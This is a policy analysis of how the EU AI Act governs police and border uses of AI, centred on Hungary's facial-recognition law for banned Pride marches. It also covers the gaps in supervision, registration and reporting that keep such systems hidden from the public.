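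- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. Each use must be limited in time, place and the people sought, and a court or independent authority must approve it. If the police start without approval in an urgent case and are then refused it, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not make a decision that harms someone based only on the system's output.

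A national law that permits these exceptions may be stricter than the Act but not looser. Attending a banned march falls well outside all of the exceptions. Attendees faced at most a fine, and even the organisers faced only one year in prison.

### Live identification or a later search

The ban applies only if identification happens in real time. A later search of recorded footage is a high-risk use.

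| | Real time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the Act | Banned, with three exceptions | High-risk |
| Rules apply from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |
| Approval | For each use | For each use, except to make a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |

If Hungary's system identified people retrospectively rather than in real time, the AI Act placed almost no restrictions on it in 2025. A European Commission spokesperson said that spring that the plan's legality would depend on which kind of software the police used, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

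The Hungarian government's best argument would be that the system compares still images one at a time. An officer has to choose a frame from the footage, submit it and look through five possible matches, while a live system scans every passing face. The AI Act's preamble describes later identification as using material created before the system is used on the people shown in it.

EDRi notes that the Act's definition of real time also covers "limited short delays", so that nobody can avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Pride marches last for hours, and EDRi argues that the police could identify someone who was still marching, because they can open petty-offence proceedings on the spot and send images straight to the system. Hungarian law does not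 require them to wait until the demonstration is over.

EDRi is right that the law allows the system to operate in real time, but that does not show that anyone used it that way. Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time use, so the same software could break the ban in one search and comply with it in another. An inspector would need to compare the time of each recording with the time of each search, and could probably do so within a day using the ministry's logs, if it keeps them. Outsiders have only the text of the law, and the authorities refused even to say how fast the software was.

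A second dispute is whether policing petty offences counts as "law enforcement", which the Act ties to criminal offences. EDRi claims that Hungarian data law treats petty offences as criminal, but the definition it quotes gives this less support, because it lists petty offences separately from crimes. EDRi's argument from EU case law is better. The Court of Justice also considers the nature of an offence and the severity of the penalty, and in 2021 it treated Latvian traffic offences as criminal despite their label in national law. Organising a banned march was a crime in any case, and cameras used to find an organiser also film everyone else.

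### If Hungary had claimed national security

In February 2026 Prabu and Wisniak wrote that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exclusion. If it had, the argument probably would have failed, given the Commission's view of demonstrations and the Court of Justice's rulings on serious crime. Hungary would have found it very hard to explain how a €500 fine protects the essential functions of the state.

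But someone would have had to bring the case. Until a court rejected the national-security claim, a Hungarian supervisor that asked for the software's logs would have faced a dispute over its authority to ask. The government could also have cited the claim to refuse information requests, although it refused most of the important ones without it. Karolina Iwańska, who leads ECNL's work on digital rights, said at the event Qubit reported on that governments may use national security as an excuse, and that only national oversight, which varies by country, could then check the claim.

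A national-security claim would have suited covert surveillance better than fining or deterring marchers. To fine marchers, the police needed an offence, a procedure and evidence they could use openly, and the government had to tell people about the cameras to frighten them into staying at home. Szabó believes the warning worked even without fines, because people had learned that they could be identified later if they attended. The record turnout suggests that the threat did not stop the march, though it may have kept some people away. A government that only wanted a list of its opponents would have no reason to pass a law or warn anyone. It could have an intelligence service compile and keep the list, and the public might never find out.

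### Who could have acted in Hungary

The ban applied from February 2025, but national authorities could enforce it only from 2 August, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The Budapest march took place between those dates, when the ban already bound the police but no authority could penalise them for breaking it. The Pécs march took place two months after the August deadline, when Hungary should have had a working supervisor.

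Hungary later chose a minister as its market surveillance authority, but the Act requires police use of remote biometric identification to be supervised by the data-protection authority or another equally independent body. Each member state also decides whether its public authorities can be fined under the Act, so the maximum penalty of €35 million for breaking a ban may not apply to a police force.

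Hungary's data-protection authority, NAIH, could act without settling whether the system counts as real-time, because separate EU rules allow the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, whether live or later. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union complained to NAIH in July 2025 about the refusal to disclose information on the system. The introduction to NAIH's *Report* (2026) presents its supervision of AI in 2025 as a review of how banks use it. ECNL wrote in 2026 that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged", while its partners were preparing submissions to NAIH. Hungary cut short the previous data-protection commissioner's term when it created NAIH in 2012, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this had violated the commissioner's independence.

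A national court can apply the AI Act's ban directly, without waiting for a supervisor to act. The natural claimant would have been a marcher whom the police had identified and fined, but the police fined nobody. The Kúria heard several challenges to bans on demonstrations and overturned at least one ban, but those cases were about whether people could assemble, not the cameras. In one dispute over the Pride ban, the Kúria considered the matter outside the Court of Justice's jurisdiction, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

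The European Court of Human Rights would be the last resort. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, cites the court's judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*. The Moscow police had used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and the court found a breach of his right to private life. That precedent would help a Hungarian marcher only if they could show that the police had used the technology on them, or that the law itself put them at sufficient risk.

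### The complaints to the Commission

The Commission responded quickly at first. Heise online's *Pride parades* reports that in March 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law. Simon and colleagues asked the AI Office to obtain technical details from the Hungarian authorities, including how quickly the police could connect to the system. The Office cannot compel a police force to answer such questions. The Commission can ask a government for information under member states' general duty to cooperate, but if the government refuses, the Commission's main remedy is to sue.

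Two days before the Budapest march, the American digital-rights group EFF wrote that it had joined EDRi and nearly 50 other organisations in urging the Commission to act, and that the Commission had not responded. On 29 September, five days before the Pécs march, campaigners wrote to Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, in *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025). The next day, in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), ECNL and two partners called for infringement proceedings, a fast-track procedure and an interim order suspending the laws.

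No formal reply to the September letter is public. In spring 2026 a TrueQueer blog post, *Hungary Charged Its Own Capital's Mayor for Organizing Pride*, quoted the Commission as "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities". The post cites no source, so this is weak evidence, but if the quotation is accurate, the Commission had at least questioned Hungary. There is no public record of infringement proceedings over the facial recognition rules.

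The EU uses infringement proceedings to make member states follow EU law. The Commission often starts with informal questions. It then sends a letter of formal notice, which the government usually has two months to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the alleged breach and usually sets another two-month deadline. After that, it can take the state to the Court of Justice. The stages before court often take a year or more, and a judgment takes roughly two more years. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission normally has to return to the Court to ask for a fine. The Commission decides whether to open proceedings, and campaigners cannot force it to.

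The case over Hungary's 2021 law was slower still. The Commission sent its formal notice in July 2021, a month after parliament passed the law, and its reasoned opinion that December. It filed the case in December 2022, and the judgment came in April 2026, ten months after the Budapest march. The Court can act faster through interim orders. In July 2021 it ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges, and that October it fined Poland €1 million a day for not complying. The Commission would have had to file a case against Hungary before it could ask for a similar order.

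Such a case would not have needed proof of what the police did at the march. In 1974 the Court ruled against France for keeping a discriminatory rule on ships' crews, even though the French government said it no longer applied it, because keeping the rule in law made people uncertain about their rights. The Commission could have made the same argument about a Hungarian law that did not exclude live identification. Hungary would have replied that its police must obey the AI Act whatever national law leaves open, but a marcher deciding whether to attend could hardly have relied on that.

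### How the public found out

People learned about the facial recognition plan because parliament had to pass a law. Journalists reported it, and campaigners used statutes and the few answers they received to information requests to work out how the system operated. There is no public account of an AI supervisor discovering any of this. As of early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no announced enforcement of any of the Act's bans, in Hungary or elsewhere.

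The campaigners showed that the new law allowed the authorities to use facial recognition on marchers, but not whether they had used it. The campaigners could read the law within days, but more than a year later they had no confirmed match of a marcher's face. A supervisor with access to the ministry's computers could have checked whether there were any matches.

The AI Act's annual reports on live face recognition might not have filled this gap, because the police initially decide whether a search is live. A force that regards its software as comparing still photographs will not send a notice, so the annual report could show no live searches even if officers had identified people during the march.

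## Police and border systems that the Act covers but the public cannot see

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a police force that searches recorded footage for faces will have to report on its searches every year to two national authorities. The Act does not require either authority to publish the report or send it to the Commission. The police and their suppliers will have to write down a fair amount about their systems, but very few people will be allowed to read most of the Act's records on police and border AI.

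### The closed part of the EU database

The Commission must run an EU database of high-risk AI systems. Providers register their systems, public authorities register the systems they use, and an authority may not use a high-risk system that is not in the database. Anyone will be able to look up the entries in most fields. For example, if a welfare office uses software to decide who qualifies for a benefit, the public will be able to read which data the software uses, roughly how it works and what the office concluded about the software's effect on fundamental rights.

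Article 49(4) puts police, migration, asylum and border systems in a separate section that only the Commission and the responsible national supervisors can open. The entries there are also shorter, as the lists in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act show. They include the provider, the product and its purpose, the authority that uses it and the countries where it is available, but not the data, the operating logic or the impact assessment's findings. A provider that concludes a police system is not high-risk does not have to give its reasons in the entry, so a supervisor who doubts the conclusion must request them separately.

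The Act is unclear on whether national supervisors can see each other's entries, but the Commission can see them all. The AI Office's staff could therefore count how many police forces have registered face-matching software and which companies supply it. No other record gives the Commission such a broad view of state AI systems. But the entries don't show how often a force uses a tool or on whom.

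The police lobbied for this secrecy. *Automating Authority*, an investigation of AI in European policing and border control by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. According to an internal document that Statewatch obtained, the board's lobbying led to changes in the Council's position on the Act, including one on the mandatory publication of the AI systems that police use or develop. The board may well have exaggerated its own success. Governments also had their own reasons for secrecy, since a criminal gang could adapt if it knew exactly what a force's software could do, though it would learn very little from a product's name and purpose.

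### Reports on live and later face recognition

As of December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published any of its annual reports on live face recognition. These reports should include the number and results of decisions on police requests to use the technology.

The delay has several possible causes. The reporting duty has applied since February 2025, but the Act sets no date for the first report. Live recognition also needs a national law, and many countries still had no supervisor to notify. There may have been little to report.

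The reporting duty is also flawed because, under Recital 36 and Article 5(6) of the Act, it applies only to supervisors that the police have notified. A supervisor that has not been notified does not have to report, so the Commission cannot distinguish a country whose police never used live recognition from one whose police used it and told nobody. If every supervisor had to report, even when the figure was zero, each would at least have to ask the police.

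Article 26(10), which covers later identification, requires the police to record each use in the case file and show the record to the market surveillance authority or the data-protection authority on request. They must also send both authorities an annual report, which may combine several deployments. Unlike the reports on live use, these have no official template or minimum content, so a force could argue that a single total was enough. Such a total would reveal no more about searches after demonstrations than the one Hungary's forensic institute gave for 2024.

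The police may leave "sensitive operational data" out of all these reports. The Act defines this as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This does not cover everything the police would like to keep secret. Disclosing the number of searches that followed demonstrations in a given year would rarely endanger a trial, so a supervisor would have good grounds for insisting that the police report it. But the police decide first what to leave out, and the supervisor may not notice the omission.

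### Impact assessments and rights bodies

Article 27 lists what a public body's fundamental-rights assessment must contain. For the detectives' search tool, the police would have to describe how they planned to use it, how often and for how long. They would also have to identify the groups it was likely to affect, the specific risks to them, who would oversee the tool and what would happen if something went wrong. No other document in the system requires the police to consider the people in the case files.

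The AI Office writes the questionnaire for the assessment, but the answers go to the market surveillance authority. The Office could still use the questionnaire to ask whether a police force expects to use the system at demonstrations or on members of political organisations. This question would fit the duty to identify affected groups, and every force would have to answer it in writing. A force that later did something else would have to update its answer or explain the discrepancy.

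The Omnibus lets public bodies refer to their data-protection assessment instead of repeating it. This saves work, but a supervisor may receive a form that mostly points to another document.

The Omnibus also changed how the national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents. Under the original Article 77, they could request documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or the police if it does not have them. A small equality body may find this easier than dealing with a software company itself. But it now depends on the authority's cooperation, which can be a problem in countries where the authority is too deferential. The body keeps any powers it has under national law, and if the documents are insufficient, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test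 of the system.

Article 78 requires rights bodies to keep what they learn confidential. The rules are stricter when a police, immigration or asylum authority has built its own system. The technical documentation then stays on the authority's premises, and only supervisory staff with the right security clearance may read it or obtain a copy. A supervisor with no cleared staff would be unable to exercise its right of access.

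Article 78 leaves some room for publication. If national authorities have given the Commission confidential information about police or border systems, and disclosing it would jeopardise public and national security, the Commission must first consult the authority that supplied it and the body that uses the system, but does not need their consent. However, supervisors must delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, so a monitor comparing ten years of police practice might find that the early records had been deleted.

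People have weaker rights to information when the police use a high-risk system. Public bodies must normally tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them, and explain its role on request. For the police, a separate EU directive governs what people are told, and it lets states delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation.

### When the records will begin

The high-risk rules start in December 2027, but many police forces will have much longer to comply. Article 111 exempts existing systems unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030 even without such a change.

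| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Police or border system introduced from 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Older system with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Older system without such a change | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The extra time covers the duties of deployers as well as providers. If Hungary keeps its face-matching software as it is, the AI Act will not require the police to report on later searches or get approval for them until August 2030. Governments therefore have a reason to buy systems before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor updates. Replacing the model that compares faces seems to be a significant change, but a supervisor might have to prove it.

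The last row of the table covers the databases that EU countries share for policing and border control. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people; the Visa Information System; and Eurodac, which stores fingerprints and facial images of asylum seekers. The Entry/Exit System records non-EU travellers at the border, and ETIAS screens visa-free travellers before they set out. According to Statewatch, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs such databases, is building algorithmic tools to profile and assess travellers.

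The delay for these databases is a partial exemption that lasts until the end of 2030, though Statewatch describes it as "a total exemption from the law until 2030". The Act's bans still apply under Article 111, so nobody may use the databases for social scoring, for example. The delay covers only components in service before 2 August 2027, and whoever evaluates one of the databases must take the Act's requirements into account. Data protection law also applies throughout.

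For monitoring purposes, though, Statewatch is mostly right. Until the end of 2030, the Act does not require anyone to register the older components, document their accuracy or assess their effect on people's rights. The provision on databases also lacks the condition about design changes, so eu-LISA could apparently alter an older component in 2028 and keep the later deadline. Some delay is justified because rebuilding software that every border post depends on takes years, but documenting what the software does takes much less time.

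Most of the people in these databases are not EU citizens and cannot vote in the countries that hold their data, so the databases matter less for domestic political power than police face recognition does. The Schengen Information System is a partial exception, because a government can enter an alert that makes police in other countries discreetly record where a person travels, and could misuse it to track an opponent abroad.

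### Who supervises the police

The AI Omnibus widened the AI Office's competence but left most police and border systems with national supervisors. Article 74(8) requires an independent supervisor for high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections in general, and this requirement applied to Hungary's face recognition. The supervisor must have its own staff and budget and may not take instructions, and its members are protected against dismissal for political reasons.

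An interior ministry therefore cannot lawfully supervise its own police under the Act. Hungary's minister can still supervise other systems, such as software that decides on welfare benefits.

Countries have approached this requirement in different ways:

- Denmark's 2025 AI law made the data-protection authority one of three supervisors. The authority decides its cases independently, but it belongs administratively to the Ministry of Justice, which is also responsible for the police.
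- The German government's 2026 bill proposed an independent chamber inside the telecoms regulator. This keeps supervision away from the interior ministry, but the country's data-protection authorities argued that the Act had intended the task for them.
- Italy's 2025 AI law gave market surveillance to the National Cybersecurity Agency, whose head the prime minister appoints. The agency would have trouble meeting the conditions for police AI. The law left the powers of the data-protection authority unchanged, so that authority could take over this part of the work.

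None of these arrangements has a track record yet. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, noted that states were still designating their authorities. It also gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement of the Act's bans, a year later than the date given by the Future of Privacy Forum. Both dates have a basis in the Act, because the chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025 and the chapter with the rules on investigations and complaints followed a year later. At the time of the Pécs Pride march in October 2025, a Hungarian supervisor could in theory have imposed a penalty, but it would not yet have had the Act's powers to investigate.

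### Europol, Frontex and eu-LISA

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees Europol and Frontex under the Act, has the same kind of access to documents as a national supervisor.

Europol stores large amounts of data from police forces, companies and the web, and according to Statewatch it is adopting machine learning and better face recognition to analyse this data. Frontex is deploying new surveillance technology at and beyond the EU's borders. Both agencies also help set priorities for EU security research, so they influence which tools will exist in a few years.

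Internal documents obtained by Statewatch describe a planned Europol test environment with two areas. In one, staff could test new algorithms on live operational data about real people. The AI Act's exclusion for testing, which does not cover tests in real-world conditions, probably applies because the environment is isolated. The European Data Protection Supervisor would then have to rely on data protection law, as it did when it ordered Europol to delete data in 2022.

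Article 49(4) gives the Commission and national supervisors access to the closed part of the database but does not mention the European Data Protection Supervisor. Article 3 probably solves this, because for systems that EU bodies use, it treats references to national supervisors as references to the European Data Protection Supervisor. It is less clear whether the 2030 deadline for older systems applies to EU agencies. The deadline covers systems meant for "public authorities", but other articles list EU agencies separately. If the agencies do not count as public authorities, their existing tools would have to comply only after a significant design change.

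Supervision is also divided within a single case. Suppose an algorithm in ETIAS flags a foreign journalist and a national official then refuses her permission to travel. The European Data Protection Supervisor could examine eu-LISA's algorithm, while a national authority would examine the official's decision. The two would have to share their findings to learn whether the official had simply followed the algorithm.

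### What an annual report could contain

More information about state AI reaches the Commission than the public will see.

| Record on police or border AI | Who receives it | What the Act makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Commission, national supervisors | Nothing |
| Decisions on live face recognition | National authorities, then the Commission | Aggregated figures |
| Annual report on later face recognition | National authorities | Nothing |
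| Impact assessment | National supervisor | Nothing |
| Use of banned systems and measures taken | National supervisor, then the Commission every year | Nothing |
| Serious incident | National supervisor, then the Commission | Nothing |
| Emergency authorisation of a high-risk system that has not completed its checks | Commission, other member states | Nothing |

The emergency authorisations are worth monitoring. In urgent cases, the police can start using a high-risk system before it has completed the normal checks and ask for authorisation afterwards. Statewatch doubts that any AI system is effective enough to justify such shortcuts. The Commission can object to each authorisation, and would be able to see if one country granted far more of them than the others.

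The AI Office could compile a short annual report from the records it receives. The report could give the number of registered police and border systems in each country, their purposes and main suppliers, the number of emergency authorisations and serious incidents, and the national laws that permit live face recognition. These totals would reveal little about any investigation. The report would show which tools governments have, and journalists and members of parliament could ask about a sudden increase in one country.

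It would contain almost nothing about how the police use those tools, because the impact assessments and the reports on later face recognition stay in the member states. Aggregated data from these two sources would make the largest difference. Suppose two countries of similar size reported 3,000 and 40,000 later searches, and the courts in the second had never refused a request. A monitor would have reason to examine the second country, though the figures would not prove abuse, since that country might just have more cameras. Monthly figures by type of offence would be even more useful, because they could show whether searches had jumped after a banned demonstration.

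The Office may already be able to ask for such data. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and under Article 112(8) national authorities must give it the information it requests for that review. Search totals would be relevant to two criteria for the high-risk list: how widely a system is used and any imbalance of power. A government could object that the Commission was using a review of the law to investigate its police, so the Office would have to ask every country the same questions and use the answers in the review.

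The first review included nothing like this. In May and June 2025, the Office asked governments through the AI Board whether the two lists needed changing. Most of those that joined the discussion of the bans saw no need and said there was little concrete data so far. The Commission published the results almost a year later. It had also consulted the public and searched databases of AI incidents, which mostly contain cases that are already public.

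Even with better data, the report would depend on what the police chose to record. Supervisors can check a sample of those records against the case files and the systems' automatic logs, which the police must normally keep for at least six months. Where a country has no working supervisor, nobody would check the records, and the Office might receive no figures. It could still publish the table with that country's row left empty.
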